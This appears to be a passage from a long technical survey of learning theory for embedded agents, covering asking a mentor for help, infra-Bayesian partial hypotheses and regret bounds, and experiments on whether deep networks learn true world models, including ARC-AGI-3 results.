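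Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent then never asks in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk each time is only 0.000025, but the agent's chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" do not meet this condition, because an adversary can keep choosing distances near the unknown limit. But the class of such rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest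 number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This is enough if nobody can concentrate the inputs too heavily on the hard cases.

The algorithm combines two parts:

1. It runs exponential weights over a finite set of policies that approximates the class. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Before following the policy it has picked, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks.

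The weights make mistakes rare, and the familiarity check limits the harm each one can do. Both the regret and the share of rounds with questions go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. When each input is a single number, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 questions in a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that some assumption like local generalization is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. That can be impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not concentrated.

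### When actions change what comes next

An important gap in the 2024 model is that, like ordinary regret, it compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a form of policy regret, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each then faces the results of its own actions.

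They build their agent from an ordinary learner in three steps, called reductions:

1. They take a learner that normally sees the right action after every round, and let it ask only in randomly chosen rounds.
2. They add a familiarity threshold. The agent follows the learner if the mentor has taken the proposed action in a state within that distance, and asks otherwise.
3. They prove that any agent whose total risk goes to zero in the earlier model also has low regret when actions change later states. This step doesn't change the algorithm.

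Local generalization now also requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar state lead to similar probabilities for the next state. The third step works, roughly, because if an agent has a small total probability of being diverted into worse states, its expected loss in each of the T rounds is at most that probability. The total regret can still grow, but the regret per round goes to zero.

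A low threshold limits the loss from each mistake but makes the agent ask constantly. For states that are single numbers, the paper sets the threshold at 1/√T. If we ignore constants and set L and the VC dimension to 1, a million rounds allow about 330 mistakes with a loss of at most 0.001 each, for a total of 0.33. A trillion rounds allow about 21,000 mistakes, but the loss from each is at most a millionth, so the total falls to 0.02.

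The guarantee weakens quickly as states gain dimensions, because the agent needs examples from all over the state space. With ten dimensions, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^(21/22). Over a million rounds, that is more than 500,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The authors suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this number considerably.

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance with a mediocre adviser, while this one aims only to match its mentor. But it can handle infinitely many states and needs no hypotheses about how the world works. The realizability assumption now applies to the policy class, which must contain the mentor's policy. That seems a more modest requirement for an embedded agent, since a person's way of handling a task may be much simpler than the world they do it in.

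The guarantee still fails if the class leaves out the mentor's policy. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds. If each state is a single number, a million rounds then include about 10,000 mistakes, each with a loss of up to 0.001. The bound on the total loss rises to 10, which guarantees nothing, and it keeps rising with more rounds. The mentor's policy must also be a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. A doctor who decides differently when tired at midnight follows such a rule only if the state includes the time or the doctor's tiredness.

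The agent must also judge similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, they have to be far apart in the agent's measure of distance. An agent that compared spots only by size would find the larger one familiar and wouldn't ask for help.

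## Infra-Bayesianism and partial hypotheses, from 2020

An agent can know something true about the world without being able to describe all of it. A driver who knows that a certain bridge closes at night doesn't need to predict who else will be on the road. A Bayesian learner can't use such knowledge alone as a hypothesis, because Bayes' rule requires every hypothesis to give a probability for every observation. In 2017 Kosoy proposed incomplete models, which are hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. In 2020 she and Alexander Appel developed the idea into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and choice for agents whose hypotheses are partial.

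### A true description of part of the world

Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is a 1, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the learner could find. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give each odd bit a probability of being 1, say 0.5. If 90% of the odd bits are 1s, the hypothesis is false, even though it predicts the even bits perfectly.

A partial hypothesis can specify that the even bits are 1s and leave the odd bits open. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions under which every even bit is certainly a 1. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in this set, so it stays true whatever the odd bits are, even if a rival chooses them after reading the learner's program. A partial hypothesis can just as easily express a rule with some randomness, which the Solomonoff prior may be unable to learn. If the rule is that each even bit is a 1 with probability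 0.9 regardless of the earlier bits, the set contains all distributions with that property.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that embedded agents need a theory of this kind because no agent can specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can do. One reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to work out most of its predictions. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two functions an unknown function is. Given a network of people, the first returns the size of the largest group who all know each other, and the second returns the size of the largest group in which nobody knows anyone else. Both are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own tests can ask about a network of ten people who all know each other, and the answer will be 10 for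 the first function and 1 for the second.

The reply was that such cases are rare, because a hypothesis class that someone can write down and an agent can learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. An agent with a credal set values an action by its worst-case expectation, the lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives it. The agent then takes the action for which this value is highest, a rule called maximin. Including the mixtures doesn't change the choice, because a mixture's expected reward is an average of the expected rewards under the distributions it mixes, so it can't be lower than all of them.

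*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red the same as one that pays $100 on black, but value both bets less when the ball comes from the second urn. A Bayesian can't do this, because the values of the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. If the agent's credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40.

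Gelb describes a game in which this caution prevents steady losses. An opponent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the player can answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the answers and can predict the player's replies, so it asks a question that the player will get wrong if there is one. The player would get both right only a quarter of the time, so answering loses about $0.48 on average.

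A Bayesian who assumes their reply doesn't affect the question or its answer will always play. Under any single distribution, either yes or no has a probability of at least 0.5, so the better reply has an expected gain of at least $0.05. An agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question will decline, because any fixed pair of replies could lose $0.48 on average.

Kosoy notes that with a credal set, a randomised decision can be better than any fixed one. In this game, a player who decided by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict would be right half the time and gain an average of $0.05 per round.

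### Pessimism about everything

Kosoy answers the worry that worst-case planning is paranoid by describing the opponent in the calculation as only a mathematical way to express caution about risks with no known probabilities. The worst case must also come from the credal set, so if a hypothesis gives a bridge a 99% chance of holding, the worst case under that hypothesis can't include more than a 1% chance of collapse.

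But an agent with only one hypothesis never becomes less cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two levers. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both chances can change at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first lever keeps giving more rewards, because an adversary might be luring it. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct for an agent that knows only these limits. But the agent misses a considerable number of rewards if the first lever in fact always gives one 70% of the time and the second only 40%.

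In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the learner many partial hypotheses and require it to do well relative to every true one. Suppose the class also includes the true hypothesis that the first lever always pays at least 65% of the time. The learner then has to earn an average of about 0.65 or more in the long run. It is pessimistic only about what its true hypotheses leave unspecified. How much this helps depends on whether the class contains true hypotheses that guarantee more than the bare minimum.

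### Updating without reversing plans

The obvious way to update a credal set on an observation is to update each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. This can make an agent abandon a good plan as soon as it has to carry it out.

Suppose a light is about to turn red or green. If it turns red, the agent gets 1 and has nothing to decide. If it turns green, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a gamble that gives either 1 or 0. The credal set contains two distributions, P and Q, and all their mixtures.

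| | P | Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of green | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Chance that the gamble pays, given green | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Expected total if the agent plans to gamble | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Expected total if it plans to take the sure 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Before the light changes, the agent plans to gamble. Once the light turns green, if the agent updates P and Q separately, the gamble is worth 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. The worst case is 0.2, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 instead. Its actual policy therefore guarantees only 0.75, and beforehand it would have given up as much as 0.15 to stop itself from changing its mind.

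The separate updates discard the facts that made Q harmless. Under Q, a green light was unlikely, and the agent would nearly always have received 1 from a red light.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information. For each distribution, it stores the probability of what the agent observed and an offset, which is the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. Under each distribution, the value of an option is then

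probability of the observation × expected reward after it + offset.

After a green light, P has a probability of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, and Q has a probability of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.90 under P and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92 under Q. These values are the same as before the light changed, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Without the offset, the gamble would be worth 0.40 under P and 0.02 under Q, and the sure option would be worth 0.25 under P and 0.05 under Q. The sure option would have the better worst case, so the agent would again reverse its plan.

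A final step rescales the values so that an option that always pays 0 is worth 0 and one that always pays 1 is worth 1. In the example, this step subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, which makes the gamble worth 0.8 and leaves the sure option at 0.5. With only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and can't affect the choice, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an update rule of this kind in 1993.

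However, the update depends on what the agent wants. If a red light had given no reward, both offsets would have been zero and the agent would have taken the sure 0.5 after the same green light. Two agents with the same credal set and evidence can therefore end up with different updated sets because they assign different values to a branch that never happened. Because the infra-Bayesian posterior depends on rewards, unlike an ordinary one, it is better understood as a guide to action than as a description of what is probably true.

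### Regret against partial models

Appel and Kosoy use these ideas to define a new kind of regret. A model assigns a credal set to every action. It is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of results belongs to the set for the action the learner takes. The distribution may change from round to round and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Several models can be true at once. For a true model and T rounds,

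regret = T × the model's maximin value − the learner's expected total reward,

in the worst environment that fits the model. The maximin value is the most that someone who knew the model could guarantee per round.

A learner with low regret against every model in its class earns almost the highest reward that any true model in the class guarantees. This is a best-in-class guarantee, but it compares the learner only with true models. Appel and Kosoy describe the realizability assumption as much weaker and more realistic than usual, but it is still needed. The model under which anything can happen is always true, but its maximin value is usually the lowest possible reward, so the guarantee is useful only if the class also contains a more informative true model.

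One round can be a whole episode, with a complete policy as the action, so that a model can describe how others respond to the learner during the episode. For example, if each episode is a new 100-move prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 104 and has no ordinary regret. The best policy cooperates for 99 moves and then defects, which earns 302. If the class has a true model of tit-for-tat, always defecting has a regret of 198 per episode.

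For episodes with a fixed length and a finite number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy's learner has a regret bound that grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But with ten steps per episode, ten states and two actions, the other factors in the new bound multiply √T by about 450. Even without the constants and logarithms, the learner would need about 200,000 episodes before the bound fell below the maximum possible regret. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve the same rate.

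The learner makes its forecasts with a prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true model, that model's bettor would profit reliably until it had more wealth than the whole market contains, which is impossible. With 1,000 models, there is a 99% chance that the forecasts' total squared distance from a true model's credal sets is at most 12.2, however many rounds there are.

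Another bettor profits when the market expects too much reward. A market with partial models needs this bettor because a forecast can agree with a true model and still be wrong. For example, if a lever gives a reward of 0.8 and the model specifies only that the reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 fits the model but is too high.

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proves a similar √T rate for bandits, which are repeated choices that don't change the learner's later situation. In one example, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and the average total number of trips is constant. The split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The learner can estimate the total without predicting the split, and looks for settings that keep waiting times low even for the worst split.

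*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses hypotheses that each give a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, such as all the places a car could be in one second, depending on what its driver does. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. The hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis. Depending on the class, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of the number of predictions, or grows in proportion to the number of predictions.

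Partial hypotheses can also be much slower to learn. Suppose there are 1,000 switches and 1,000 hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, a different switch always turns on a lamp, while the other switches may or may not. If every hypothesis made a definite prediction each time, a learner could follow the majority and make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With these partial hypotheses, the learner may make 999. If it predicts "on or off" for the reliable switch, the lamp comes on and the learner can't tell that it made a mistake. If it predicts "on" for another switch and the lamp stays off, it eliminates only one hypothesis.

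### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In their main test, one of two levers pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has only these payoffs, while in a risky world the better-paying lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 steps.

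The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has none and plans for the worse of the two kinds of world. Both types of agent use the same prior over which lever gives more reward. The greedy Bayesian always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
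| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a 99% prior on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when its prior was right, but far worse when its prior was wrong. The wrong prior gave it little reason to avoid the dangerous lever, and a 1% risk of catastrophe on each of 100 pulls means a 63% chance of at least one. Thompson sampling with the same wrong prior hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

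The prior had to be very wrong to cause this. In a risky world, the dangerous lever loses an average of 10 per pull through catastrophes, while its ordinary rewards are 0.4 higher than the other lever's. A greedy Bayesian that knows which lever gives higher ordinary rewards will therefore avoid the dangerous lever if it assigns a probability above 4% to a risky world.

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its reward. Its median regret of 39.6 means it gave up 0.4 on 99 of the 100 steps. Even after allowing for the 1% of worlds that were risky, the better lever was worth about 0.6 per pull and the other only 0.3.

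The experiment tests a wrong prior rather than a hypothesis class that lacks the truth, because both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses. If the designers had not thought of the risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent would also have pulled the dangerous lever. The agent could carry on after a catastrophe and do better, so the catastrophes were not permanent traps.

### Failures that low regret allows

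David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory with Kosoy, thinks its general guarantees are still weak. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he shows that a policy can have low regret against a class of partial hypotheses and still do something obviously foolish.

A version of his argument uses a hot stove. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step it touches the stove and 4 points for each rainy step, whatever it does. A faulty policy touches the stove for as long as rain and sunshine strictly alternate, and never touches it after the first exception. If the only hypothesis is that the weather can do anything, the worst case for a sensible policy is constant rain, which loses 4 points per step. Under alternating weather, the faulty policy loses an average of only 3 points per step, 2 from the rain and 1 from the stove, so constant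 rain is its worst case too. The faulty policy therefore has almost no regret. But if the weather does alternate, the agent keeps touching the stove forever.

Adding the hypothesis that every second step is dry solves this problem. Under that hypothesis, a sensible policy has a worst-case loss of 2 per step and the faulty policy has a worst-case loss of 3, so a learner with low regret can't follow the faulty policy.

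The added hypothesis need not capture the whole pattern. Matolcsi considers a sequence that depends on whether each step's number is divisible by a square above 1. If it rains on exactly the steps whose numbers are not, it rains about 61% of the time. A simple partial hypothesis is that it never rains on steps divisible by 4 or 9, which allows rain on at most 67% of steps. In the worst case under this hypothesis, a sensible policy has a loss of about 2.67 per step. A policy that touched the stove whenever the weather followed the full pattern would have a loss of 3.43, so a low-regret policy cannot do this either.

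This is an advantage over ordinary hypotheses, which are true only if they describe the sequence exactly. But the agent needs true hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen to it. If it has unexplained good luck, it may lose its guarantee about the stove, even after many burns. Matolcsi suspects that a class with enough such hypotheses would have to be very broad and detailed, and he doubts that anyone can usefully specify what would be enough for an agent smaller than its world.

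One proposed remedy is a hypothesis that everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most some fixed amount. Matolcsi objects that no averaging period works. If the period is 100 steps, ever-longer spells of rain and sunshine will eventually make the hypothesis false. If it is the agent's whole life, the class must allow hypotheses that refer to the length of that life. One of these might be that the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by spending half its life touching stoves.

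In the discussion below the essay, Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to test whether doing so is sometimes beneficial. She said that any learner must explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned that the stove burns, and that it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that low regret does not rule out the behaviour, but she expected natural algorithms to avoid it. For instance, an agent that always follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis will touch the stove only if one of those hypotheses recommends it.

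She also looked for a stricter standard. She first considered requiring the agent's policy to converge to one that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She then noticed that two partial hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class may sometimes have to touch the stove, because there is always some way doing so might help.

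Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. She points to deep learning, where simple algorithms work well in many different domains. This is indirect support at best, because it suggests that simple methods can learn a great deal, but not that they learn the partial hypotheses an agent would need for a guarantee.

The problem of traps remains unsolved, and Matolcsi notes that infra-Bayesianism was never meant to deal with it. The most general learning result he reports assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, however the environment behaves within the limits of the hypothesis. An ordinary environment is a special case of a partial hypothesis, with one distribution in each set, so the heaven-and-hell example still applies.

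## Whether deep-learning agents have the problem in practice, in the 2020s

Most of the agents in these theories are too slow to run. Most AI systems in use are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's loss on a set of examples. Each setting of the weights defines a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the network's hypothesis class is the set of all such rules.

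### Three causes of error

A trained network can make errors for three reasons:

1. No setting of the weights fits the world.
2. Some setting does, but training does not find it.
3. Several settings fit the training data equally well, and training picks one that is wrong elsewhere.

Suppose the true rule squares a number. A network that can only multiply its input by one constant and add another can't express this rule. A more flexible network can express it, but training might stop at a poor approximation. And if all the training inputs are 0 or 1, the rule "repeat the input" has zero training loss, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But it gives 3 instead of 9 for an input of 3.

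Only the first cause is a failure of realizability. A larger network may fix it, but would not help with the third cause. Bayes' rule would not help with the third cause either, with or without tempering, because the two candidate rules fit every example equally well. The learner needs a different kind of data, such as an input of 3.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this in-context learning as amortized Bayesian inference: the network learns once, during training, how to narrow down the possible tasks, and reuses that method on every prompt. On this view, a network in use has a second hypothesis class, made up of the tasks in its training data, which may not include every rule its weights could express.

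Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this view in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using problems for which they could calculate the Bayesian answer. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and one output. To get the output, they multiplied each input by the corresponding hidden number, added up the results, and added noise. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million. They then compared the transformers with two Bayesian learners, one that considered only the training tasks and one, called ridge regression, that considered every possible list of eight numbers.

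With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and the turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the first learner below that point and more like ridge regression above it, where it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

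The first learner has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained network would have made the same predictions. The transformer did well on new tasks only because training did not reach the weights that would do this.

The result counts against the idea that a network's hypotheses are always limited to its training tasks. But the new tasks were still weighted sums with the same kind of noise, so a hypothesis class of all weighted sums contained the truth. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) mentions work from 2024 in which capable transformers stayed close to Bayesian predictors for several families of functions, but departed from Bayes' rule on functions outside their training families. Theory gives little guidance about such cases. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as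 examples accumulate, but assumes that this task is in the set of possible ones. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer and the Bayesian predictor generally shrank with more training prompts and longer ones, but a transformer close to that predictor is close to the truth only if the predictor is too.

### A large network in a larger world

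One argument that non-realizability hardly matters in practice is that neural networks are very expressive and developers train them on very broad data. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an optimistic view called the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this view, as larger networks learn more tasks, fewer rules fit all the tasks, and networks tend to find simple rules. Different networks should therefore converge, perhaps on the process that generates reality.

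The thesis contrasts this with Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, also from 2024. According to this hypothesis, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment in many decision problems. More computing power allows larger networks, but Javed and Sutton argue that it also makes the world more complex, partly because the world contains the other computers.

The argument from expressiveness assumes the network can be as large as necessary, but any actual network has a fixed size and does a limited amount of computation for each output. If the next observation depends on a calculation a thousand times longer than that, and the calculation has no shortcut, no setting of the weights can produce the answer in one step. The network could write down intermediate results and finish in about a thousand steps, but this helps only if it finishes before the observation arrives.

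Other agents cause a different difficulty. An opponent with a copy of the network's weights can use Putnam's recipe to make its forecasts wrong. Different weights might predict this opponent perfectly, but if the network adopted them and the opponent copied them, the forecasts would be wrong again, however large the network.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, so its surroundings limit it whatever its size. The paper then tests how well networks keep learning new predictions as their own behaviour changes. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep learning, while deep linear networks did better the larger they were. Linear networks can express only weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have, so they can't have done better because of a richer hypothesis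 class. The nonlinear networks seem to have failed because of how they learned.

An agent's own actions can also take it into situations that its training data do not cover. Suppose a delivery robot trains on records of human drivers who never took a certain ramp in the rain. Two settings of its weights may have the same loss on those records, although one predicts a safe trip down the wet ramp and the other predicts a crash. This is the third cause of error, not the first, and the true rule may well be in the class. More records of the same drivers will not show which setting is right, and testing them on the wet ramp could destroy the robot. A mentor could tell the robot which prediction is right, but the robot would have to know to ask.

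### Small errors in planning

A network's estimates are usually slightly wrong even on familiar inputs. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that such small errors can make learning to act enormously harder.

Suppose an agent makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row, which lead to one of 1,048,576 rooms. One room contains a reward of 1 and the others contain nothing. The agent has a complete map but doesn't know which room has the reward. It describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and estimates the option's value as a weighted sum of them. About 11,100 features can be chosen so that, for any policy, some set of weights estimates the value of every option to within 0.1. Even so, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the reward.

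The proof uses features that point in almost perpendicular directions. Setting the weights equal to the rewarding room's features gives an estimate of exactly 1 for that room and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other room. Until the agent finds the reward, every room it tries gives a reward of 0. That result is within 0.1 of the estimate for the tried room, whichever remaining room holds the reward, so each failure rules out only one room. The agent is in the same position as Hutter's agent with the 20-bit password, even though its features looked informative.

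In worlds without randomness, such as the rooms, the number of attempts would grow much more slowly if the features could express the values exactly, at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. But Du and colleagues also prove that even if some choice of weights always picks the best action by a clear margin, finding those weights can take exponentially many attempts. The class then contains the truth about what to do, but the data that reveal it are hard to get. If an expert demonstrates the best policy, the agent again needs far fewer attempts.

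Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, work out what an agent can achieve if it accepts a worse action. Suppose it has d features, and the best weights estimate every reward to within ε. By testing about 4d ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen actions, it can find one whose reward is at most about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

below the best, however many actions there are. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, about 630 tests are enough to come within 0.03 of the best. In the example of the rooms, the same formula gives about 30, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

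Planning over many steps adds to the loss. For an agent with a simulator and a discount factor γ, Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound proportional to ε√d/(1 − γ)². With d = 100 features and an error of ε = 0.001, the bound is 1 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, ignoring constants. If each reward is at most 1, the largest possible discounted totals are 10 and 100, so the bound is useful when γ is 0.9 but guarantees nothing when γ is 0.99 and the agent looks ten times further ahead.

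Approximation error does much less harm in ordinary prediction. If the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, the average squared error after n examples is roughly d/n + ε², so the number of features d does not multiply the approximation error ε. A few bad estimates hardly change this average. But an agent looks for the option with the highest estimate, which may be one it has overestimated.

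These are worst-case results, and a critic can fairly object that real rewards usually leave some clues. Du and colleagues reply that in their tree of choices, almost any set of features causes the same difficulty. But their reply is about features chosen at random, and a trained network's features are not random. The theorems show that low average error does not guarantee good plans, but they don't show how often networks fail this way.

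### Orbits and pendulums

Experiments can test more directly whether a network that predicts well has learned how its world works. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

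They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × one body's mass)) and didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

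The researchers saw something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks were trained only to predict legal moves, so mistakes about the board that left those moves unchanged didn't increase the loss. Wrong beliefs about unobserved quantities are one of the five failures that Demski and Garrabrant listed, but here they can arise even when the class contains the truth.

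Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why Vafa and colleagues' network had not learned the force behind the orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each bin, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have learned the force. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise to the positions in training so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.

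The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. To get something like Newton's law, Liu and colleagues also had to limit the network to the most recent positions. Over short intervals, Newton's law gives the next position from only the last two, while fitting an ellipse requires a longer record.

A network with a long record could in principle have used only the last two positions, so its hypothesis class probably contained the Newtonian rule. The simulated planets did not affect each other, so ellipses were just as accurate as Newton's law. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by making the hypothesis class smaller. This supports the view that such failures come mainly from training and data. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and an embedded agent's designers usually don't know the laws of its whole environment.

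The same question arises for agents that plan with a learned model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent has to swing up a pole on a moving cart. Each system turns its observations into an internal state and predicts how its actions will change that state. The paper compared these predictions with the internal states the systems computed from the actual observations.

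DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. When the systems learned CartPole from images, the predictions of all three systems drifted from the true motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Their internal states usually contained accurate information about positions but less about velocities, which a single image doesn't show. Predictions were more accurate when the systems received the true positions and velocities directly.

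Three to six numbers describe the full state in these tasks, so some setting of the weights probably fits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward lets a system learn shortcuts that work only for its task, or that the parts of the system that choose actions make up for errors in its model. LeWM learns its model without rewards and then plans with it, so it has no such shortcut, and its predictions were not good enough to earn high rewards.

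Someone who thinks a best-in-class guarantee is enough could say that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 succeeded, since they raised the pole. The objection is that a model that works for only one task is little help with the next. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks whose errors were consistent with the true Othello board also learned new tasks about the board more easily.

### Unfamiliar games

Putting an agent somewhere new is a stronger test of its hypotheses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does this with games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must work out both the rules and the goal. People with no special training can solve all the games. A system that takes twice as many actions on a level as a typical successful person scores 25% for that level.

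When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and this one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with an earlier OpenAI model is Astra's 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

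The rise is evidence against the claim that networks are helpless in environments they have not seen. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra kept short symbolic notes on where the objects were, how they moved and what to do next.

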